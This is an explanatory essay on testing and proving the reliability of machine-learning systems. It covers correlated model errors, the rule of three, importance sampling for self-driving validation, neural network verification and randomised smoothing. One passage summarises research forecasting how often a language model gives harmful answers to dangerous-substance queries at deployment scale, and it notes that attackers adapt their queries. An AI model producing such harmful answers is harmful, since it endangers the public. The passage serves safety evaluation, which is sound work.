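In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When several models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The paper concludes that the group "knows" the answers but cannot identify them by voting. That conclusion is doubtful, because 15 random guesses at a question with four options include the right one 98.7% of the time. The comparison between the vote and the best model does not have this problem.

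Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) had three models estimate the probabilities of 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Averaging three forecasts with errors of equal size reduces the typical error by 42% if the errors are independent, by 32% if their correlation is 0.2, and by only 8% if it is 0.77. Part of the correlation is unavoidable because outcomes are partly chance. If an event with a true probability of 20% happens, every well-informed forecaster is wrong in the same direction.

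*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) distinguishes errors that vary between a model's attempts, such as slips in reasoning, from systematic ones, such as gaps in knowledge. Voting among repeated attempts can correct the first kind. It can also reveal a gap in knowledge if the guesses differ, as with the three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai, and the system can abstain when no answer has a majority. If every attempt repeats the same false answer, only a check against another source of information can help, such as searching the relevant law or running a program's test suite.

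### Unfamiliar games

Novelty benchmarks test whether a model can handle situations its training data do not cover. One such benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan the moves. People can solve all the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%, which seemed to strongly support the view that models fail outside their training data.

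In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, and the Standard one gives every company's models the same simple interface. With the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing memory, Astra scored 99.9%.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why the harness matters so much. After each move, the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of dropping old moves, the older model GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost three times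 as much on the public games.

| Model and games | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Part of the apparent limit therefore came from the test setup. But the models also improved a great deal, since Astra scored 62.7% in the official test, where Sol had scored only 7.8% with the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns that the many reports comparing Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% mixed these two effects. It also notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none.

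ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient, because a machine might need many more moves to discover the rules. With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful person on 96% of the levels. In a separate test where it could run code, Astra wrote programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a route finder, added rules for combat and patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened.

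These results refute the claim that a learned model must fail in any environment it has not seen. They are weaker evidence about open environments such as public roads. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and goals, contain no chance events and share one format. A model can also try a move in a game and learn from a bad result, whereas a car's first wrong reaction to an unfamiliar object may cause a crash.

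A model with a high score can also be unreliable on individual tasks. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of tasks that models can complete, based on how long a skilled person would take. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a 50% success rate on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes, but reached 80% only on tasks of 27 minutes.

These figures are also relevant to the argument about compounding errors. If the model failed at a constant rate per minute of work, a 50% success rate at 289 minutes would imply an 80% success rate at 93 minutes, rather than the observed 27. Failures were therefore more common on short tasks, and less common on long ones, than they would be at a constant rate. This is likely because some tasks are hard for the model regardless of length. Identifying those tasks would help more with them than making the model's steps more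 reliable in general.

### Where the conditions still hold

LeCun has since shifted his emphasis. In the slides for *World Models* (2026), he leaves out the formula for compounding errors and acknowledges that AI can write code and win mathematics competitions. He now argues that models which generate every detail of their data cannot learn from video and other continuous, noisy signals, and so cannot learn to clear a dinner table. Written steps and voting do not answer this objection. But he proposes a different network that predicts only abstract features, so even on his account the limit belongs to one family of designs. His proposed planner also feeds its own predictions back into itself to plan several actions ahead, so its errors could compound too.

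Other limits remain even when a model can make several passes and check its work. No amount of reasoning, voting or computing can replace the thermal sensor for interpreting the dark blurs from the night camera.

Some systems must answer too quickly to write out their reasoning first. A model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning at 100 tokens a second takes ten seconds, and in that time a car moving at 100 kilometres an hour travels about 280 metres. A network that triggers emergency braking has to answer almost immediately, so the limits of a single pass still apply to it.

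## How small a failure rate testing can show

A network that triggers emergency braking has no time to check its own answers, so engineers need to know its failure rate before it goes on the road. A system may already fail less than once in a hundred million hours even if nobody has run it long enough to know.

### The rule of three

If a system's true failure rate is p, the probability that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is about e^(−pn) when p is small. This probability drops to 5% when pn reaches 3, because ln 0.05 is about −3.0. A system with a failure rate above 3/n would therefore pass all n tests less than 5% of the time, so passing them all bounds the rate at 3/n with 95% confidence. For example, a thousand tests without a failure bound the rate at 0.3%. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/n.

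Dietterich uses the example of a lorry on a motorway and sets the acceptable risk at one death in 10^8 hours. By the rule of three, it takes 3 × 10^8 hours without a death to show that a self-driving lorry meets this target. That is about 34,000 years of continuous driving for one vehicle, or 3.4 years for 10,000 vehicles.

Even a system that is safer than the target may fail this test. A lorry that is twice as safe as the target causes 1.5 deaths on average in 3 × 10^8 hours, so it has only a 22% chance of causing none. For a 90% chance, it would have to be about 28 times as safe as the target. If one death occurs, the bound rises from 3/n to 4.7/n, and the fleet needs 4.7 × 10^8 hours in total to pass.

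The rule also assumes that the test hours are independent and resemble later use. If all 10,000 lorries drive through the same dry summer, even a very large number of hours provides little evidence about the failure rate in winter.

Strictly speaking, the count restarts with every change to the software, because a new version may fail where the old one did not. This is a particular problem for neural networks, since retraining can change all the parameters at once and engineers cannot easily confine the effects. If the manufacturer updates the software every month, 10,000 lorries collect only 7.3 million hours with each version. A month without failures puts an upper bound of 4.1 × 10^−7 per hour on the failure rate, which is 41 times the target.

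### The original arguments

Butler and Finelli argued in 1993 that it would take far too much testing to show that software in aircraft and other life-critical systems meets its required failure rate, which was between 10^−7 and 10^−9 per hour. Showing a rate of 10^−9 takes 342,000 years of running one machine without a failure. They concluded that methods that extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers fix faults would also need far too much testing.

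In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a person should believe after a clean test. Suppose this person initially considers all failure rates equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the probability that the system runs for another s hours without one is

t/(t + s).

When s = t, this probability is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of failing in the next 1,000 hours, which is far too weak to support a claim about 10^9 hours. From the same starting point, the person should also be 95% sure that the failure rate is below 3/t, so the rule of three gives the bound for someone who begins with no relevant knowledge.

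Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the argument to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American traffic caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the rate to within 20%, rather than only bounding it, requires about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) puts the general requirement at hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions.

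The arithmetic is sound, but it covers only evidence about how long a system has run and how often it has failed. A large fleet in service will eventually collect that evidence, but by then the public will already have been exposed to the risk. The arithmetic also does not show that a system is unsafe.

### What earlier evidence can contribute

Engineers usually have some relevant knowledge before they start testing. They may have years of data from a similar system, or a proof that covers part of the design. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with test results, so the test can be shorter.

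Suppose engineers are 90% sure that the lorry's failure rate is 10^−9 per hour, well within the target of 10^−8, and see a 10% chance that they have overlooked a fault. The lorries then run for 5 million hours without a failure, a sixtieth of what the rule of three requires for that target. How much this should raise the engineers' confidence depends on how often an overlooked fault would cause a failure.

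| Failure rate with the fault | Probability of the fault before the test | Probability after 5 million clean hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−6 per hour | 10% | 0.08% |
| 10^−7 per hour | 10% | 6.3% |
| 2 × 10^−8 per hour | 10% | 9.2% |

All three failure rates exceed the target. The test practically rules out the worst fault, because lorries with that fault would probably have failed about five times. It barely changes the probability of the mildest one. Engineers who think only serious faults are possible can therefore finish testing after 5 million hours. Those who think mild faults are also possible need far longer, and the test data cannot settle which group is right.

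The Bayesian reply is correct that the full 3 × 10^8 hours are not always necessary, but much of the justification must then come from the prior, the probabilities assigned before the test. Littlewood and Strigini anticipated this reply and argued that a short test can justify an extreme claim only for someone who already nearly believed it. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* similarly notes that methods that calculate one overall confidence score for a safety case need reliable confidence values for each part of the argument, and that these values are partly subjective.

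### Sampling dangerous cases more often

Engineers can also shorten a test by devoting more of it to hard cases. Suppose one traffic scene in 10,000 contains a vehicle that cuts in sharply, and a self-driving car crashes in 1% of these scenes and in no others. Its crash rate is then one in a million scenes. Engineers would have to simulate about 50 million randomly drawn scenes to see 50 crashes.

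Importance sampling gets the same number of crashes from 10,000 scenes, in four steps.

1. The engineers write down how often each kind of scene occurs in real use. This is the distribution P, and here P(cut-in) = 0.0001.
2. They choose a second distribution Q that contains more dangerous scenes, for example Q(cut-in) = 0.5.
3. They run 10,000 tests drawn from Q. About 5,000 contain a cut-in, and about 50 of these end in a crash.
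4. They give each crash the weight P/Q, here 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, because the test contained 5,000 times as many cut-ins as real traffic does.

The estimated crash rate is 50 · 0.0002/10,000, or one in a million, which is correct. In general, with f(x) = 1 if scene x ends in a failure and 0 if it does not,

failure rate ≈ (1/n) · Σ f(x) · P(x)/Q(x),

where the sum runs over the n scenes drawn from Q. On average the estimate equals the true rate for any Q that includes every scene in which the system can fail.

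An estimate that is correct on average can still be too low in almost every test. Suppose the car also crashes in 1% of scenes with low sun, which make up another one scene in 10,000, and nobody suspected this. The true crash rate is then two in a million. The 5,000 ordinary scenes in the test have only about a 0.5% chance of including a crash in low sun, so the engineers will almost certainly report one in a million. If such a crash does appear, it receives a weight of about 2, and the estimate jumps to roughly 200 in a million. These rare overestimates keep the method correct on average, but it usually misses half of the danger, and the 50 observed crashes make the estimate look precise even then.

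### A runway detector

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, searched automatically for dangerous cases in a neural network that finds the runway in pictures from an aircraft's forward camera. A flight simulator produced the pictures, varying only the angle of descent and the distance to the runway. The network failed if it did not detect the runway. For P, the team assumed that angles cluster around 3 degrees and that short distances matter more than long ones.

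After each round of tests, a statistical model that took little compute to run predicted which combinations of angle and distance would make the network fail. The next round tried three new combinations: one where the prediction was uncertain, one at the edge of a predicted failure region, and one inside such a region. The first two choices also favored combinations that are likely in real landings, though less strongly as the search went on.

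In 999 tests, the network failed 571 times (57.2%). The estimated failure rate under P was 5.8 × 10^−3, or about one in 170, so 999 tests drawn directly from P would have produced about 6 failures. An estimate based on 6 failures has a margin of error of roughly ±80%. The team's estimate settled after just over 400 tests.

Moss and colleagues used the surrogate model to predict the outcome at 250,000 combinations on a grid. They calculated the failure rate by weighting each predicted failure by its probability under P, rather than by reweighting the 999 tests themselves, so the estimate also depends on the model's predictions. On three artificial problems with known failure rates, the estimate was within 1% of the true rate after 999 tests. But the search has to keep looking for new failure regions. In one of these problems, which had two separate failure regions, a version that only refined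 the edges of regions it had already found was wrong by 94% after 90 tests, while the full method was wrong by 4%.

This is good evidence that a guided search saves tests when only a few conditions vary. It is weaker evidence about very rare failures, because one in 170 is not rare by aviation standards. The grid also becomes impractical with more conditions, such as weather, time of day and roll angle. With 500 values for each of six conditions, it would have more than 10^16 points. Moss and colleagues recommend other sampling methods for such cases. They report that engineers are using their guided search to supplement the usual certification procedures for an autonomous cargo aircraft.

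### Finding failures and training on them

Tests that concentrate on failures can also supply training data. *AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) started with recorded traffic scenes and changed another vehicle's path to make a self-driving system crash. The new path had to be physically possible for a car and could not collide with other road users or with the route the human driver had taken, so the crash was avoidable in principle. The software then altered the recorded laser-scanner data to match the new path, ran the self-driving system on the altered data and scored the result. A search algorithm repeated these steps to find the path on which the system performed worst.

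Because the search alters sensor data, it can expose mistakes in perception as well as in planning. One system, for example, hit two pedestrians who had been hidden from view. Across four systems, the average collision rate on the altered scenes was 32.8%. The table shows the results of retraining one of the four, P3.

| Training of P3 | Collisions in recorded scenes | Collisions in altered scenes |
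|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.5% | 32.0% |
| With extra practice on difficult recorded scenes | 7.0% | 21.1% |
| With altered scenes added | 7.3% | 17.7% |

Retraining on altered scenes removed nearly half of the collisions in such scenes, but training on difficult real scenes alone achieved about three quarters of that improvement. Retraining also had a small drawback, raising sideways acceleration in the recorded scenes from 3.09 to 3.29 metres per second squared.

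These percentages are not crash rates for normal driving, because the researchers selected recordings in which a collision was especially likely and made each system commit to a five-second plan after seeing one second of data. A real car would keep revising its plan. Even if the test were realistic, searching for the worst path would show only that a failure exists, not how often other drivers behave that way. *AuthSim* (2025) reports growing concern about whether generated driving scenes are authentic, since most methods focus on producing more collisions.

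A fixed collection of altered scenes also becomes less useful when the software changes. Wang and colleagues designed scenes against the simplest of the four systems, which crashed in 25.2% of them. P3 crashed in only 6.8%, less often than in the unaltered recordings. A low collision rate on old test scenes may therefore mean only that the new software has different weaknesses.

Dietterich proposes turning the search into a cycle. Engineers collect a first sample in the real world, train the model, and build a simulator and check it against reality. They then use a statistical model to pick cases that are dangerous or poorly covered, simulate these cases, add them to the training data and retrain. They repeat this until they have covered the range of conditions and the hazards well enough. He presents AdvSim as an example of one such round and leaves open how much additional rounds would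 help.

This way of collecting data deliberately ignores how often each case naturally occurs, so the share of failures in the collection does not measure risk. Dietterich therefore adds a separate final step, in which engineers fit a model of normal operation, simulate dangerous situations more often than they occur in that model, and reweight the harmful outcomes accordingly.

### Accelerated driving tests

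Feng and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole stretches of traffic instead of single scenes. In their simulator, the vehicles around the car under test drive as people do in recorded traffic. At selected moments, one of them may make a dangerous move, with a probability learned by a neural network. The network is difficult to train because almost nothing in ordinary traffic leads to a crash. The researchers therefore removed the uncritical time steps from the training data. In one experiment, these made up 99.3% of all time steps.

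The table gives results for one simulated car on a two-lane motorway, with 400 metres of driving in each test.

| | Ordinary simulated traffic | Accelerated test |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per test, before reweighting | 1.58 × 10^−7 | 3.21 × 10^−3 |
| Tests needed for a margin of ±30% | 1.9 × 10^8 | 9.1 × 10^4 |
| Distance driven in these tests | 76 million km | 36,000 km |

The accelerated test needed about 2,100 times fewer runs. In a simulated German roundabout, the gain was similar.

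To check the reweighted results, the team also ran 234 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic. The two sets of results agreed on the rates of different types of crash within the precision of the experiment, but the ordinary tests produced only about 37 crashes, too few to reveal a difference much smaller than a third. A different training procedure for the dangerous vehicles led to more crashes but underestimated the crash rate.

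Accelerated tests are much easier to repeat after a software change. The same simulated traffic worked for a second model of car without adjustment, and again reduced the number of tests about a thousandfold. A developer could repeat 91,000 short simulations for every new version, but could not repeat 76 million kilometres of driving.

Feng and colleagues measured the savings against ordinary traffic in the same simulator. They take this simulated traffic to represent real traffic because they built it from recorded driving. They made part of the test more realistic by putting a real car on a test track and surrounding it with virtual vehicles. This uses the car's real brakes, steering and tyres, but it doesn't test whether the car can see other traffic, because a camera can't film a virtual vehicle.

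### Forecasting rare behaviour of language models

The same problem is larger for language models because developers may test a model on a few thousand queries and then release it to users who send billions a day. A test of 1,000 queries with no failures bounds the failure rate at 0.3%, which still allows three million failures in a billion queries.

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query may produce a harmless answer on one attempt and a harmful one on the next. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore gets more information from each test query by estimating the probability p of a harmful answer, instead of recording only whether one answer was harmful. The estimate comes from repeating the query many times or from the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words. A query with p = 0.5% is a near miss,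 although it would usually pass an ordinary test.

The team found that −ln p for the worst query, the one with the highest p, often falls as a power law as the number of queries grows. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has p = 0.0045% and the worst of 1,000 has p = 0.67%. The values of −ln p are 10 and 5, so it halves when the number of queries grows tenfold. If this continues, −ln p will be 2.5 for the worst of 10,000 queries (p = 8%) and 1.25 for the worst of 100,000 (p = 29%). Jones and colleagues fit such a curve to the ten highest values of p in the test.

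They tried this on several versions of the language model Claude, with queries that asked for instructions for making dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Over all combinations of test size and deployment size, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, whereas a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries was too low in 72%. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they give developers false confidence.

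If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast this total risk as well as the risk from the worst single query.

A forecast within a factor of ten is useful for deciding whether a model needs more work before release, but it is too rough to show that a rate lies just below a limit. The largest deployments in the experiments were about a thousand times the size of the test, and forecasts for billions of queries assume that the pattern continues. The method also assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues point out that attackers may adapt their queries to the model, and that users may find new uses for it as its abilities grow.

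### The assurance gap

Importance sampling needs far fewer tests than plain sampling, but it depends just as much on the distribution P. If vehicles cut in ten times as often in a new city, the true crash rate in the earlier example is ten in a million, while the test still gives an estimate of one in a million. Running more tests with the old P makes this estimate more precise but does not correct it. Engineers who learn the new frequency can correct the estimate by changing the weights, but this does not help with a kind of scene they never included. Moss and colleagues stress that their estimated failure rate depends heavily on the choice of P, and they recommend learning P from flight data.

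The simulator's fidelity matters in the same way. If the simulated car crashes in 1% of cut-ins but a real one would crash in 3% because its brakes respond more slowly, the estimate is a third of the true rate, and reweighting cannot correct it. For the runway detector, Moss and colleagues suggest flying some of the simulated approaches and comparing the results. This can check the simulator only in conditions that are safe to fly in.

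Burton and Herd's *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* expresses both problems in a formal definition of acceptable safety. Let M be the model, i an input and M(i) the output. A(i) means that the input satisfies the assumptions about the operational design domain, such as dry roads and clean sensors. G(i, M(i)) means that the output keeps its guarantee, for instance that it locates an obstacle to within 20 centimetres. The strictest requirement would be that G holds for every input that satisfies A. Since some errors will remain in any realistic application, the definition asks only that

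Pr[G(i, M(i)) given A(i)] ≥ AC.

AC is the acceptance criterion, for example 99.9999%, and the probability depends on how often each input occurs in use.

Nobody knows these frequencies exactly for something as complex as road traffic. Engineers can instead calculate the share of failures in a sample, counting every case equally. The difference between this estimate and the failure rate in use is the assurance gap. For the driver-assistance system that makes more errors in rain, the gap was 3.4 percentage points in the rainy region.

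Engineers can sometimes allow for the gap by considering several distributions. The National Academies propose benchmark tasks in which a model must keep its risk below a limit across a range of scenario frequencies. If between 1 and 10 of every 10,000 scenes contain a cut-in, the crash rate in the example is between 1 and 10 in a million, and the car must meet its target at the higher rate. The committee warns that a model trained to cope with every distribution in the range may be extremely cautious and perform poorly. It suggests combining robustness with methods that adapt as conditions change.

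This works only if engineers can state a credible range. Burton and Herd use a scale by the economist Sheila Dow to describe what happens when engineers cannot. The table shows the scale applied to the self-driving lorry.

| Level | What is uncertain | Example | What engineers can state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the outcome of a chance event | whether a fatal crash will happen in the next hour | a probability |
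| 2 | the estimate of that probability | whether the rate is below 3/n | a confidence interval |
| 3 | whether the evidence is complete and valid | whether the test included enough snow, or whether the simulated brakes behave like real ones | at best a subjective probability |
| 4 | how the situation works and what belongs in the analysis | whether the list of scenarios leaves out something important | a qualitative judgement or a ranking |

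The rule of three and importance sampling reduce uncertainty at level 2. A billion simulated hours could make the confidence interval extremely narrow without reducing uncertainty at levels 3 and 4. Uncertainty at level 4 cannot be reliably quantified, because a probability requires a known set of possible outcomes. A safety case that includes a failure rate of 10^−8 therefore also needs qualitative arguments that the test conditions and the simulator are adequate.

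Burton and Herd give the example of a network that must recognise pedestrians. Engineers cannot list everything that a pedestrian might look like, so no test can cover the whole category, and nobody can calculate how much is missing. Engineers can restrict where the system operates, keep collecting observations once it is in use, or change the task so that the system must detect every obstacle, human or not.

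## What can be proved about a model

A test covers only the cases that someone ran. A certificate covers every case in a stated set, including those nobody thought of. For a model M, a set S of inputs and a property G, it is a proof that

G(i, M(i)) holds for every input i in S.

This statement contains no probabilities, so it holds no matter how often each input occurs, and even if an opponent chooses the inputs. But engineers must define S and G exactly. For example, S might be all images that differ from one photograph of a stop sign by at most 8 in each colour value, and G the property that the model outputs "stop sign".

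### Bounding a small network by hand

The simplest way to obtain a certificate is interval bound propagation, which replaces each number in the network with a range. Take a network of three units that decides how strongly a car should steer back to the middle of its lane. The input x is the car's offset in metres, from −1 (left) to 1 (right). Two hidden units compute

h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x),

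and the output unit adds them, so y = h₁ + h₂. A unit that replaces negative numbers with zero in this way is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

1. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1.
2. After the negative values become zero, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1.
3. The sum y therefore lies between 0 and 2.

The upper bound of 2 is valid, but it doesn't prove the property. The true maximum is 1, because y is the size of the offset. The bound is loose because step 3 doesn't account for both hidden units depending on the same x. When h₁ is 1, h₂ must be 0. In a deep network, the slack grows with each layer. If each layer made the range twice as wide as necessary, ten layers would make it about 1,000 times too wide.

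One remedy is to split the input range. h₁ is 0 for x between −1 and 0, and h₂ is 0 for x between 0 and 1, so y is at most 1 in both halves. Another remedy is to bound each unit by a straight line in x instead of a constant. Over the whole range, h₁ is at most (1 + x)/2 and h₂ is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and gives y ≤ 1.

Loose bounds are a reducible limit. The best verification tools now combine line bounds with splitting, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Designers can also include the interval bounds in training to make the finished network easier to verify.

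### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

The first substantial proofs concerned ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, and a prototype replaced the table with 45 neural networks that take up less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. It receives five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn.

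Each ReLU either passes its input on or returns zero. A network with 300 ReLUs has 2^300 combinations of these states, or about 2 × 10^90, and is linear within each one. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids checking most of these combinations by extending the simplex algorithm, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. It lets a ReLU's input and output be temporarily inconsistent, repairs the inconsistencies one at a time, and splits the problem into two cases only when the same ReLU has needed five repairs. Splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to resolve all the others.

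| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distant and much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advisory | 36 | proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | proved for all |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved |
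| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | no answer |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | counterexample |

Three other properties were each checked on only one network, and all three held. The 41 proofs in the first row took about 110 hours of computing. The counterexample in the last row confirmed a fault that had also appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. A failed proof attempt can still be useful because it may supply an input to train on.

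### How hard verification is

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying such networks is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

Verifying a ReLU network can be hard because the network can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose a, b and c are each 0 (false) or 1 (true). The expression 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c) is 1 if at least one of them is true and 0 otherwise. Similar units can combine many such conditions and rule out values between 0 and 1. The network's output can then reach a certain threshold exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for verifying every network would therefore quickly solve every puzzle of this kind, along with thousands of other problems for which researchers have found no fast method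 in decades.

NP-completeness limits the worst case, but many practical cases are much easier. In the 2025 competition, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem, whereas the original attempts took from seconds to days and sometimes never finished. The table shows results for the overall winner, α,β-CROWN.

| Networks | Parameters | Numbers in the input | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
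|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

On the 16 main benchmarks, the winner solved 2,575 of 2,699 problems, but 1,080 of those came from the tiny sentence classifiers. The number of parameters does not reliably predict difficulty. Some of the VGG-16 problems allowed changes to only a single pixel, which leaves few units undecided. The vision transformers were much smaller, with two or three layers, and allowed changes of only 1 on the scale from 0 to 255, yet more than a third of their problems remained unsolved. The designers of the CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks removed images that a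 quick method could verify, so these solve rates do not measure the share of ordinary images that a tool could certify.

None of the 25 benchmarks contained a language model with billions of parameters. The 2025 solve rates may already be out of date, because the competition was held again in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

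### Errors in the proofs

Verification tools can have faults, like any other program. A 2025 benchmark consisted of 50 problems with hidden counterexamples, so "proved" was always the wrong answer. One tool answered "proved" 12 times and another did so 18 times. The winning tool found all 50 counterexamples, but its own team had designed the benchmark.

Most proofs treat the network's numbers as exact, but computers round them, and different hardware can round differently. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. When they allowed a tolerance of one in a million, 19 of the 190 proofs that one tool claimed for CIFAR-100 counted as wrong. Katz and colleagues had already warned that their tool did not guarantee correct results under rounding.

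Both problems are reducible. A tool can write out its proof in full, so that a much simpler program can check every step. The competition's organisers name this as a long-term goal. Until tools do this, a safety case based on a certificate also depends on the software that produced the certificate.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify networks too large for these methods, because it only requires running the network many times. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter gave it its standard form in 2019. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, classifies each copy and returns the most common label.

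Suppose a share p of all possible noisy copies gets the label "stop sign", and p is above one half. The answer then cannot change unless someone moves the original image by at least

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and moving the image moves the whole cloud. The worst case for the defender is a flat boundary, with every copy on one side labelled "stop sign" and the cloud moving straight towards the other side. If a share p of the cloud starts on the "stop sign" side, the boundary is σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from the cloud's centre, so "stop sign" keeps its majority until the centre has moved that far. With σ = 0.5 and colour values between 0 and 1, a share of 84% gives a radius of 0.5, and 97.7%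 gives a radius of 1.

The certificate applies to the majority vote, not the original network. It also has a small chance of being wrong, because the system estimates p from a sample. If all of 100,000 copies get the same label, we can be 99.9% confident, by the reasoning behind the rule of three, that p is at least 99.993%. The certified radius is then 3.8σ, the largest possible with 100,000 copies at that confidence.

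Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a system classifies correctly with a certificate for a given radius. Cohen and his co-authors reached 49% on ImageNet with a radius of 0.5 in 2019. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% in 2022 by using an image generator to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it.

A radius of 0.5 is small when the image is large. An ImageNet picture typically enters the network as 150,528 numbers. If an attacker spreads a change of length 0.5 evenly over all of them, each moves by only 0.0013, or about a third of one step on the scale from 0 to 255. If every value can change by 8 steps, the usual limit for CIFAR-10, the total change can reach a length of about 12. Certifying that radius with 100,000 copies would require a σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the full range from black to white, which would leave almost nothing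 of the picture.

Several proofs from 2020 show that other kinds of noise do not help much. If the attacker's limit applies to each input value separately, the largest change that smoothing can certify shrinks roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of values. This limit is irreducible for methods that use only the vote shares and must work for any underlying network. Methods that use the network's internal structure, such as bound propagation, are not subject to this limit but have other difficulties with large networks.

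### What Rice's theorem rules out

A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 shows that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or all lack it. Critics sometimes cite this theorem to argue that proof is hopeless in principle.

The proof uses the halting problem. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will ever print the word "launch". For any program P, a programmer could write a second program that runs P with its output switched off and then prints "launch". The second program prints the word if and only if P stops, so the checker could also determine whether P stops, which no program can do for every P.

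Rice's theorem doesn't apply to the ACAS Xu networks, because it is about procedures that must work for every program. Each network performs a fixed number of operations and then stops. Its ReLUs have finitely many on-off combinations, so a computer could in principle check them all. That might take longer than the age of the universe, but the problem is still decidable. Like the diagonal argument about hallucination, the theorem shows that every checker fails on some program, though not necessarily one that anyone wants to use.

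Engineers can also refuse to run any program that doesn't come with a proof. A checker for such proofs never has to solve the general problem. It will reject some safe programs because nobody has found a proof for them, so designers need to write programs that are easy to reason about. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, a 2026 plan for a British research programme, gives the example of seL4, an operating system core with a formal proof of correctness. seL4 withstood sustained attacks by test teams on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

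The theorem applies more directly to a language model that can write unlimited text and run programs. Such a system can simulate any computer, so no procedure can predict the behaviour of every such system. However, limiting the number of steps makes the question finite, and a separate program can check each proposed action without predicting what the model will do next.

### The gap between the property and its purpose

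Even a correct proof may not establish what its users care about. For example, a proof that a model detects pedestrians would need a definition of a pedestrian in pixels, which nobody can give. If engineers had such a definition, they could use it in place of the learned model.

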